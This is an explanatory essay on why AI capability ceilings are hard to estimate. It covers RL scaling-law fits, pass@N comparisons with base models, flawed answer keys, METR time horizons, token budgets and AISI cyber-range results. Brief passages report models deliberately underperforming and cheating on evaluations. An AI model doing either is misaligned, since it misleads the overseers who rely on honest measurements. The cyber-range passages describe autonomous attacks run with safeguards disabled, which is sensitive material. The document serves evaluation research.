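Even if we knew E exactly, we could tell little from it about what a model at the floor could do. Hoffmann and colleagues compared Chinchilla with Gopher, an earlier model trained with the same computing power but four times as large and on about a quarter as much data. On a standard collection of Wikipedia articles, Chinchilla's loss was only about 0.08 nats lower, and some of that difference may have come from test text that had leaked into its training data. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects, equally well in two and worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic, and nobody could have predicted from the losses which subjects would improve.

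One reason is that the loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens have little to do with any particular ability. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the decisive step in a calculation, and a new model gives the right step a probability of 90% where the old one gave it 0.7%. The loss on those tokens falls from about 5 nats to 0.1, but the average loss falls by only 0.0005 nats. That is far less than the noise between two otherwise identical training runs, so a regulator who set limits on loss would not notice the change.

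A small amount of removable loss could therefore include some very valuable abilities. To reach the floor, a model would have to give the right probabilities for the next line of a proof it had never seen, which might require it to understand the mathematics as well as anyone could from the preceding text. It would also have to predict people's mistakes, because those are part of the text too. Developers usually want correct answers instead, so they use reinforcement learning, which improves a different measure that E does not limit.

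## Estimating where reinforcement learning levels off

In reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, the model usually attempts each problem several times. Researchers measure progress by the *pass rate*, the share of successful attempts at problems kept out of the training set. With a particular training method, the pass rate may level off far below 100%, and a developer would like to know where before paying for the whole run.

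### The S-curve

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe the pass rate R after an amount C of computing power with the formula

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start and A is the asymptote, so A − R₀ is the total gain the method can deliver. C_mid is the computing power at which the model has made half of that gain, because the denominator equals 2 when C = C_mid. B sets how steep the curve is. Going from 10% to 90% of the gain takes 81 times as much computing power if B is 1 and nine times as much if B is 2. Plotted against the logarithm of C, the curve is S-shaped, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again.

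The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, where a GPU-hour is one hour of computing on one of the chips used to train AI models. Most runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Khatri and colleagues set aside 1,000 problems and tested the model on them every 100 training steps, with 16 attempts at each problem. They left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of most fits because early progress followed a different pattern.

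To test the formula, they fitted it to the early part of a run and compared its forecast with the later results. In many runs they forecast from 8,000 GPU-hours to 16,000, and in the largest from 50,000 to 100,000. These later results stayed close to the curve. Across three repeats of one recipe, A varied by at most ±0.015, so they treat differences below 0.02 as noise.

These forecasts were easier than they sound because they covered the flattest part of the curve, after most of the bend that reveals A. For the largest run, the fitted values are A = 0.645, B = 1.70 and C_mid = 10,909 GPU-hours. By that curve, the model had made 93% of its total gain at 50,000 hours and 98% at 100,000. With the values for the standard recipe, a shorter run goes from 90% of its gain at 8,000 hours to 97% at 16,000. Such forecasts can help a developer decide whether to continue a run, but they do not show that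 anyone could have predicted the ceiling near the start.

The estimate also depends on the formula. Khatri and colleagues also fitted the largest run with A − D/C^B, the form more usual in pretraining. That gave A as 1.0 when they used the results from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, and 0.74 when they started from 5,000. The S-curve gave 0.645 both times, and the run did level off near 0.65, so the S-curve was clearly better here. However, the S-curve fit tried only values of A from 0.45 to 0.80. The answer for this run was well inside that range, but anyone who used the same range on a run whose curve had not yet started to bend could not get a ceiling of 0.9, even if that were the true value.

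### Choices that move the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues combined the best settings they found into a recipe called ScaleRL. Several changes to the recipe or the model moved the fitted asymptote by more than the margin of error.

| Change | A before | A after |
|---|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer (in an earlier recipe) | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Attempts per training step, from 768 to 2,048 | 0.610 | 0.645 |
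| Longest permitted answer, from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens | 0.610 | 0.645 |
| A larger model, Llama-4 Scout | 0.610 | 0.710 |
| Attempts per problem, from 16 to 32, with the same total | 0.610 | 0.595 |

The last change is within the margin of error. The choice of loss function, which determines how strongly each attempt changes the model, also had a large effect on A. Other choices, such as how the training program averages the loss over attempts and rescales the rewards, mainly affected how quickly the model approached A.

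Whether a setting changes the ceiling, A, can depend on the rest of the recipe. More precise arithmetic raised A by 0.09 in the earlier recipe, but removing it from the finished ScaleRL recipe hardly changed A for the 8-billion-parameter model. A setting can also raise the ceiling while slowing early progress. With 2,048 attempts per step, C_mid was about four times as high as with 768, so a developer who compared the two on a small budget would have chosen 768, which had the lower ceiling.

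In the terms used for chess, A is the ceiling of a method, and small details of the method can change it. They can also change plateaus that researchers observe directly. In 2025, the ProRL project gave a model with 1.5 billion parameters an unusually long course of reinforcement learning. According to *BroRL* (2025), a later version of that model had stopped improving after 3,000 steps, and continuing in the same way eventually made it worse. Raising the number of attempts per problem from 16 to 512 restarted the improvement. The model's mathematics score was 62.6 after 98 more hours of training and 63.0 after 174, a small gain that the old method had not produced. Khatri and colleagues saw no benefit from more attempts per problem, but they tried only 8 to 32 and reduced the number of problems to keep the total number of attempts constant.

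### Why early results cannot fix the ceiling

When C is far below C_mid, the term (C_mid/C)^B is much larger than 1, and the 1 in the denominator makes little difference. Without it, the formula becomes

R(C) ≈ R₀ + [(A − R₀) / C_mid^B] × C^B

A and C_mid now appear only inside the square brackets. Any two pairs of A and C_mid that give the bracketed expression the same value predict nearly the same early results, however different their ceilings are.

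Suppose R₀ is 0.2 and B is 1. With A = 0.6 and C_mid = 100, the bracket is 0.4/100, or 0.004. With A = 1.0 and C_mid = 200, it is 0.8/200, which is also 0.004.

| Computing power C | Pass rate with a ceiling of 0.6 | Pass rate with a ceiling of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.204 | 0.204 |
| 10 | 0.236 | 0.238 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 0.56 | 0.87 |
| Unlimited | 0.60 | 1.00 |

At C = 10 the curves differ by less than 0.002. Even a test with 16,000 attempts, like that of Khatri and colleagues, has a standard error of up to about 0.003 at that pass rate, which is too large to distinguish them. With a hundred times as much computing power, the curves differ by 0.30.

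The curves differ in how soon they start to bend. With B equal to 1, the true gain at a tenth of C_mid is about 9% smaller than the approximation, and a researcher who could measure that shortfall could work out C_mid and then A. But the gain is small at that stage. B is also unknown, and a slightly lower B bends the early curve in much the same way as a lower ceiling would. The loss floor in pretraining is hard to estimate for a similar reason.

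Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small models of up to 1 billion parameters on records of human chess games and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Most of their runs ended before the pass rate levelled off, so instead of estimating a ceiling, they fitted a straight line to the pass rate against the logarithm of computing power. The slope grew with the amount of pretraining, so the line fitted to one model cannot simply be applied to another with different pretraining.

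### Two laws that fit the same run

A straight line of this kind is a *log-linear law*:

R(C) = R₀ + b × ln(C/C_ref)

Here C_ref is the computing power at which the line crosses the starting score, and every doubling of C adds 0.69 × b to the score. The law has no ceiling, so it must eventually fail for a pass rate, which cannot exceed 100%, but it may hold for as long as anyone can afford to train.

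In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this law against the S-curve. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a model of about 14 billion parameters, on 48,000 mathematics problems, and added 5,000 programming problems in a second run. They fitted both laws to the scores up to step 200 on five benchmarks covering mathematics, programming and planning. Each law explained more than 99% of the variation in the average score, and on many benchmarks the two curves were almost indistinguishable.

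They then continued both runs to step 350, which nearly doubled the computing power used. The mathematics run followed the log-linear law, which has no ceiling, more closely than the S-curve. The run with mathematics and programming levelled off. The S-curve forecast its average score and its mathematics and planning scores better than the log-linear law, which increasingly overestimated them. Programming and planning scores were generally erratic, and forecasts for them were less reliable than for mathematics.

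With the same model and algorithm, which law fitted best depended on whether about a tenth of the training problems involved programming. Nobody could have chosen between the laws using only the first 200 steps.

Cheng and colleagues also explain why both laws fit well. In their simplified account, a model picks a strategy for a problem and then carries it out, and training shifts probability towards strategies that work. Suppose the probability of picking a working strategy rises from a to b over the fitted part of the run. They prove that, under their assumptions, the error of either law shrinks in proportion to (b − a)², so halving b − a cuts the error to about a quarter. When b − a is small enough, both laws will fit whether or not there is a ceiling nearby.

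The fitted asymptotes confirm that early results are a weak basis for estimating the highest score a method can reach. The researchers measured computation once in GPU-hours and once in training steps, and the choice of unit should not affect that score.

| Run and benchmark | Score at step 200 | A from GPU-hours | A from training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, on AIME 2024 | 33.1% | 36.1% | 37.9% |
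| Mathematics, on MATH500 | 87.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Mathematics, on LiveCodeBench | 35.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Mathematics and programming, on MATH500 | 88.3% | 90.4% | 90.9% |
| Mathematics and programming, on LiveCodeBench | 36.7% | 48.5% | 38.0% |

AIME is an American school mathematics competition, MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems, and LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems. A fitted ceiling of 100% is the highest value the fitting program allowed. On LiveCodeBench, the mathematics run had improved by only six points, and the best fit had a ceiling of 100% and a midpoint more than a million GPU-hours away. For the other run on the same benchmark, the estimated remaining improvement was 12 points or 1 point, depending on the unit used to measure computing power. Cheng and colleagues say that such values do not establish long-run ceilings.

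The results at step 350 do not establish them either. On AIME 2024, the log-linear fit for the mathematics run rises about 4 points per doubling of computing power. It would take about 17 doublings after step 200 to reach 100%, and the run confirmed the trend for less than one doubling. The other run did level off, but the model in *BroRL* had also leveled off before a change of recipe restarted its progress.

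### Does the base model set the ceiling?

Some researchers have looked for a ceiling that does not depend on extrapolating a curve. A *base model* is a model before reinforcement learning. If training only helps the model find solutions faster that it could already produce, then the base model's best results limit what training can achieve, and anyone could measure that limit in advance.

The usual measure is *pass@N*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in N attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. At p = 1%, that chance is 1% for one attempt and 92% for 256. To estimate pass@N for a problem, researchers make n attempts, where n is at least N, and calculate what share of the possible groups of N attempts contain a success. With one success in four attempts, half of the possible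 pairs contain it, so the estimate of pass@2 is 50%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and image-based problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. In one experiment, Yue and colleagues followed a 7-billion-parameter model through training and tested it on 821 mathematics problems.

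| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Both trends can occur together. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 5% of its attempts, and after training it solves one in 90% of attempts and never solves the other. Its average success rate on one attempt has risen from 5% to 45%, but with 256 attempts it now solves only one problem instead of both.

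Yue and colleagues also compared which problems the models solved. On AIME 2024, all 19 problems that a trained model solved were among the 23 that its base model solved. They concluded that current training does not produce new reasoning abilities and that the base model limits what the trained model can do. They found one exception, a model that the AI company DeepSeek had trained on worked solutions from a stronger model. It scored higher than its base model at every number of attempts they tested.

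ProRL reached the opposite conclusion. As Khatri and colleagues describe it, training for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours on a mixture of reasoning tasks produced solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities. The difference might come from the length of training or the choice of tasks.

Newer work suggests that the total number of problems a model can solve may fall even as it learns to solve new ones. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked the problems that a base model had failed 256 times in a row. Ordinary training made some of them solvable, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. The researchers attribute this loss to continued training on problems the model can already solve. A model that succeeds once in eight attempts is practically certain to succeed within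 256, so more training on that problem cannot raise pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied. When they trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on harder benchmarks. They tested only models of about 7 billion parameters with one set of training problems.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that training does harm under similar conditions. It helps when the model's most common answer is right, and hurts when the model sometimes gives the right answer but gives a wrong one more often.

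Cheng and colleagues found that the direction of the change depends on the benchmark. Their results for the mathematics run are:

| Benchmark | One attempt, base model | One attempt, trained | 1,024 attempts, base model | 1,024 attempts, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0% | 87.1% | 97.8% | 96.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7% | 33.5% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0% | 24.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
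| CodeContests (programming) | 19.7% | 25.8% | 63.1% | 63.7% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 36.7% | 46.0% | 100% | 97.5% |
| BoxNet (planning) | 3.8% | 9.9% | 34.0% | 51.0% |

Every single-attempt score rose, but with 1,024 attempts, three scores rose and three fell. The results also depend on the starting model. After training on the same problems, Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT solved 60% of AIME 2025 questions when given 1,024 attempts at each, down from 67%. On BoxNet, the share it solved with 1,024 attempts rose from 16% to 30%, although its single-attempt success rate there fell.

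The BoxNet result rules out the simplest form of the claim, that a trained model's score at some large fixed number of attempts cannot exceed the base model's score at the same number. It does not show that training created an ability from nothing.

### What a thousand attempts can show

The differences on AIME come from very few successes, on only two of the 30 questions in each year's test. The score fell on AIME 2024 because the base model had answered one question correctly three times and another once in 1,024 attempts, while the trained model never answered either correctly. The score rose on AIME 2025 because the trained model answered one question correctly 24 times and another once, while the base model never did. A standard test on either year's changes gives a p-value of 0.5, so both could easily be due to chance.

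A model that fails a problem 1,024 times may still be able to solve it. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is 3/1,024, or about 0.29%. On one BoxNet problem, Gemma failed all 1,024 attempts before training and succeeded in 749 afterwards. Its reliability improved greatly, but the base model might still have succeeded once in a few thousand attempts.

Lucky guesses are another problem. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would get about 64% of the questions right at least once in 1,024 attempts. GPQA Diamond offers four options per question, so the base model's 100% is meaningless as a measure of scientific knowledge. The trained model scored 97.5%, probably because it kept repeating the same wrong answers on the remaining questions. To check for guessing, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest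 questions. On a set of school arithmetic problems, the base model had produced at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 they checked. They found the same pattern in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass all the tests by luck. Guessing therefore doesn't account for their result, but it makes comparisons at 1,024 attempts on AIME and GPQA Diamond hard to interpret.

Making more attempts would not settle the matter. A language model gives every possible token some probability, so it has some chance of writing any correct solution. With unlimited attempts, every base model would solve every problem that has a written answer short enough for it to produce, and pass@N would approach 100%. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even choosing tokens at random would eventually succeed. In practice, the software in these studies chose each token from only the most likely ones, keeping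 just enough of them to make up 95% of the probability. This makes some solutions impossible, but that limit comes partly from the sampling setting and not only from the model.

The phrase "what the base model can do" therefore has no definite meaning without a stated number of attempts and sampling settings. Cheng and colleagues prove that, in their simplified account, training can raise or lower pass@N just by changing how often the model uses strategies it already has. The score depends mostly on problems the model solves about once in N attempts, since within N attempts it will almost always solve much easier problems and almost never solve much harder ones.

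Looking at the solutions themselves has the same limitation. Cheng and colleagues had each model attempt 240 questions 16 times each, then sorted the answers by strategy. Training reduced the average number of strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the base model's 16. With only 16 attempts, a strategy that the base model uses 17% of the time could be missing by chance. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined models' internal workings instead. It concludes that training changes which answers models give, while the internal signals associated with arithmetic errors stay much the same. This supports Yue and colleagues, but only for arithmetic.

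The base model does limit training in a way developers can calculate. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that ordinary training has no correct solution to reinforce when every attempt at a problem fails. If a base model solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts, a training step with 16 attempts has a 0.016% chance of finding a solution, and one with 512 attempts has a 0.5% chance. Developers can raise those odds by making more attempts or by starting with easier problems that teach some of the necessary steps. They can also supply worked solutions from a stronger model, as DeepSeek did. The limit therefore depends on budget and method, and developers cannot use a base model's score at 256 or 1,024 attempts to certify that training will never exceed that score.

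## Telling a limit of the test from a limit of the system

A score can stop rising because the system has stopped improving or because the test can no longer measure its improvement. A chart of scores looks the same in both cases, so to tell which has happened, a certifier has to examine the test, starting with its answer key.

### Wrong answer keys

If the answer key to a 1,000-question test is wrong on 30 questions, a perfect system scores 97%, because its correct answers to those 30 count as errors. A system can score higher only if some of its answers match the mistakes in the key, most likely because the key was in its training data.

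Wrong keys also make good systems look more alike than they are. If a system correctly answers a fraction *a* of the 970 questions with correct keys and never matches a wrong key, its score is 0.97 × *a*.

| Correct answers on the sound questions | Score on the whole test | Apparent error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 87.3% | 12.7% |
| 99% | 96.0% | 4.0% |
| 99.9% | 96.9% | 3.1% |
| 100% | 97.0% | 3.0% |

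A system that improves from 99% to 99.9% accuracy makes a tenth as many mistakes, but its apparent error rate falls by only about a fifth. Someone who saw only the scores would probably think progress had plateaued.

This seems to have happened with MMLU, the collection of exam questions on which Chinchilla beat Gopher. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the best score was 43.9% when researchers published the test in 2020. GPT-4 later scored 86.4%, GPT-4o 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025, after which companies stopped reporting results. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so Lee puts the highest possible score without cheating at around 93%, about 3 points above GPT-4.1's score.

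The 93% figure is itself an estimate, because not every faulty question has a wrong key. Some may have no correct answer, or two. A system that picked at random among the four options on the faulty questions would match the key on a quarter of them, which would raise the limit to about 95%.

To estimate a limit of this kind, auditors need to check a random sample of the questions. Checking only the ones that the best models fail, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified, finds answer keys that reject correct answers with little effort. But it misses the wrong keys that the models happened to match, which are the ones that make scores too high.

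### Running out of hard questions

A test with a perfect answer key can still saturate. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of very difficult mathematics problems, was about 5% when it launched in July 2025. In September 2026, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

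A later model can gain at most 2.4 points on Tier 4, however much better it is at mathematics. Two months after that result, Claude produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so mathematical ability had not stopped at the level of the test's hardest problems.

Sometimes a stricter scoring rule makes it possible to measure further improvement on the same questions. Google researchers tested 18 models on *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026), a set of 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of each question, their average fell to 86%.

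A model that always failed the same 3% of questions would score 97% whether it had to answer correctly once or five times in a row. If it instead had an independent 97% chance on every try, it would get five in a row right only 86% of the time. The drop from the single-try score to the five-try score therefore suggests that many of the mistakes are occasional slips on questions the models can usually answer. It does not mean that models fail 14% of easy questions in general, because the researchers built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong.

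### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon, one of the measures that Lewis examined, is a number of hours, so it has no maximum. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete tasks, and records how long they take. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time people needed. The horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50%. It describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

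The curve has the form

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is 1/2.

To find h, METR needs tasks that the model can do and tasks that it cannot. Suppose β is 1, a tester has five tasks that each take a person 20 hours, and the model completes three. A success rate of 60% gives a horizon of 30 hours, but the 95% interval for that rate runs from 15% to 95%, so the horizon could be anywhere from 3.4 to 360 hours. With 30 successes on 50 of these tasks, the interval would narrow to between 16 and 56 hours. If the model completed all five tasks, its true success rate could be 100%, so the test would set no upper limit on the horizon.

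METR had this problem in February 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6. It estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours, but Lee reports that the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks. The longest tasks took people about 30 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate, which he remembered as 14.5 hours, to 8 or 20. The estimate was twice that of the previous leader, released two months earlier, but nobody could tell whether progress had accelerated.

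Only a month before, METR (2026) had increased the number of tasks in the test from 170 to 228, and the number that take people at least 8 hours from 14 to 31. For the previous model, Opus 4.5, this lowered the upper limit from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But people had completed timed runs of only five of the 31 long tasks, so METR had to estimate the length of the others. At METR's minimum of $50 an hour, timing one person on a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would leave their jobs for a month to do one.

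Horizon estimates also depend on the choice of curve. In a March analysis, METR (2026) found that failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve too shallow, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. For recent models, reasonable alternatives reduce the 50% horizon by up to 35% and increase the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Leaving out publicly available tasks, about 15% of the total, cut the horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 by 40% but hardly changed the estimates for most other models.

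In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the result as "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and notes that only five of the 228 tasks take people at least 16 hours. "At least" was the right wording because METR had measured a lower limit and had almost no tasks long enough to measure an upper one.

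METR then built a harder test, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, gives its newest results. The added tasks are more open-ended and would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is still doubling about every 3.6 months. The 16-hour limit was therefore a limit of the old tasks, not of the models.

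The new tasks also revealed weaknesses that the old ones could not. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Similarly, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested on Epoch AI's own work met the standard the group expects of an employee, even though two of them had the highest scores on its capability index. Work like this leaves present systems plenty of room to improve, but it has no answer key, so the results depend on the marker's judgement.

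### Does a higher success rate restore the headroom?

After the Mythos Preview result, some commentators said the model had "broken" METR's graph. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disagreed in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. He pointed out that the model had exhausted the tasks only at a 50% success rate, which he considers an arbitrary and low bar. He wrote that the same tasks leave plenty of headroom at 80% and even more at 95%.

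The formula for the curve supports him. With β equal to 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of 4 hours, a 95% horizon of about 50 minutes and a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes. METR has many tasks of those lengths, so it can still measure improvement in these shorter horizons.

METR replies that measuring a horizon at a 99% success rate would take many more tasks, and very short ones, which are harder to design and time. The result would also be more sensitive to broken tasks. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of a design mistake, no model could succeed at more than 98%, so even a perfect system would have no 99% horizon. METR adds that the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends, so it expects the same at higher rates.

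That expectation is reasonable but untested, and Marcus is right that nobody has the data. Evidence from real work gives some reason for doubt. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* looks at the length of tasks inside OpenAI on which the company's models succeed 80% of the time. From June to October 2026, that length grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. But real work is also messier than METR's tasks, so the slower growth may have little to do with the success rate.

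Marcus also treats a 50% horizon as a sign that a model is unreliable, which is only partly true. In METR's example, GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeds at about a third, always fails at about a third, and gives mixed results on the rest. Someone who knew which tasks it always succeeds at could rely on it for those.

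The success rate that matters depends on what is being certified. A company that wants to use a model without checking its work needs a high success rate, and at that level METR's old tasks still had headroom. To certify that a model is unable to do something, the rate must be very low, because a single success may be enough to cause harm. On the same curve, a model succeeds once in 100 attempts at tasks 99 times as long as its 50% horizon, or nearly 1,600 hours for a model with a 16-hour horizon. No test has tasks that long, so Marcus's headroom doesn't help certify inability.

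### A score is a lower bound on ability

A test can also limit a single model's score by giving the model too few resources. The score is a lower bound on the model's ability, since better elicitation might raise it and some models may underperform deliberately.

Even the lower bound holds only if the successes are genuine. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported finding cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capability. According to Metavert, METR said in June that it could not produce a robust time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because of cheating. METR uses software and manual checks to find suspicious runs, and several people review each one before changing its score.

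The effect of computing time is now well measured. Testers usually stop an agent once it has processed a fixed number of tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* instead tested models with a range of budgets. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on two sets of software tasks. Raising it to 5 million improved performance on mathematics and academic questions by about 22%. About 8% of the short hacking tasks in AISI's own collection were solved only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens, and some of these needed as many as 50 million.

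A token limit affects long tasks most. AISI found that an agent typically needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour, and billions for a week's work. A tester who allows 2.5 million tokens may therefore stop the agent partway through a task that takes a person a few hours and record a failure. For the best recent models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the 80% time horizon on hacking tasks from about 2 hours to about 14.

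Newer models gain more from a larger token budget than older ones, so the budget also affects how fast the field seems to be progressing. Across the past year's models, the trend in the time horizons AISI measured was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A small fixed budget could make progress seem to level off when only the test was limiting the scores.

More computing time does not always help. On HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, such as by running a program, and help little where feedback is weak or absent. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, and likewise warn that a low score at one restrictive budget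 may reflect the test's setup.

According to METR (2026), a score can be reported alone if more spending hardly changes it, provided that the tester spent a reasonable amount. If more spending still raises the score substantially, the measure has to take spending into account. The same comparison helps identify the cause of a plateau. When a model's score stays flat from 1 million tokens to 50 million, the token limit is probably not the cause, although a better agent program or further training could still raise the score.

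### How quickly a finding of inability expires

AISI uses *cyber ranges*, which are simulated computer networks, to test whether models can carry out whole cyberattacks. One of them, The Last Ones, involves 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete it, in three of ten attempts. The model did not complete a second range, Cooling Tower. About a month later, in May, AISI announced that a later checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model had completed both.

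AISI also spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. It simulates the well-protected network of a company that does sensitive research. The designers of the earlier ranges had planted a route for the attacker to find, but this one had none. To pass, a model had to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) for an administrator's account in the research part of the network. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would pass, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

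On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two models had solved its hardest cybersecurity test. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, with a twelfth cut short by a technical fault. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median cost of a run as $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both Astra models had reached the top of the pass-or-fail scale, so the test could distinguish them only by time and cost.

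AISI had switched off the models' safeguards for the test, and no security team was watching the network. A mistake in the setup let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking in from outside. One of Windows' built-in defences was off because it did not work well in the simulation. The test therefore doesn't show that these models can break into any well-defended company. In other respects it probably understates what they can do, since AISI says that larger budgets, a better agent program or a human guide could improve the results.

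Before the Astra models passed, nobody could be sure whether GPT-5.6 Sol had failed because of its own limits or because the task was impossible. AISI had not planted a route through Zero Energy, and if none existed, even a perfect attacker would have failed, just as a correct answer is marked wrong when the answer key is wrong. Once two models had found a route, they had shown that the task was possible and that GPT-5.6 Sol had fallen short, at least with the effort AISI had put into testing it.

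A finding about one model is also different from a finding about AI in general. GPT-5.6 Sol may never pass Zero Energy. METR was already testing that model in June, though, and GPT-6 Astra came out in September. If AISI had used GPT-5.6 Sol's failures to declare such networks safe from AI, the statement would have been false about three months later, and nobody would have known until somebody tested the new model. *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, CursDeGuvernare's Romanian news report on the announcement, says that cyber capabilities advanced faster than AISI expected, even though it kept raising its forecasts during the year.

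Sometimes a developer cannot show that a model lacks an ability. Under OpenAI's safety rules, a model can reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. While GPT-6 Astra was in development, OpenAI said that it could not rule out that level. That is weaker than saying the model had reached it, but it was enough for the company to strengthen its precautions.

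### How to support the claim "it cannot do this"

The evidence should show a wide margin between what the system can do and what the claim rules out. Suppose a dangerous task takes an expert 64 hours and a model's time horizon is 4 hours. Even though the task is 16 times as long as the horizon, with β equal to 1 the model would succeed in 1 attempt out of 17, or about 6%. If a larger token budget then lengthened the horizon sevenfold to 28 hours, as in AISI's hacking tests, the chance of success would rise to about 30%.

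Few testers should trust the curve that far from the data, so looking for failures on easier tasks is better. On the 32 steps of The Last Ones, Claude Opus 4.6 never finished but completed 16 on average. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and finished three times in ten. A model that never finishes might be far from being able to if it fails at the second step, but not if it gets halfway.

A score of zero on the hardest tasks can also make a system look further from solving them than it is. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, published in September 2026 by the security company Irregular, found that neither GPT-6 Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol could solve any of its "Elite" challenges, which involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. On challenges one level below, the success rate rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra. A certifier who reported only the zeros would have left out this increase,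 which was the most useful warning in the results.

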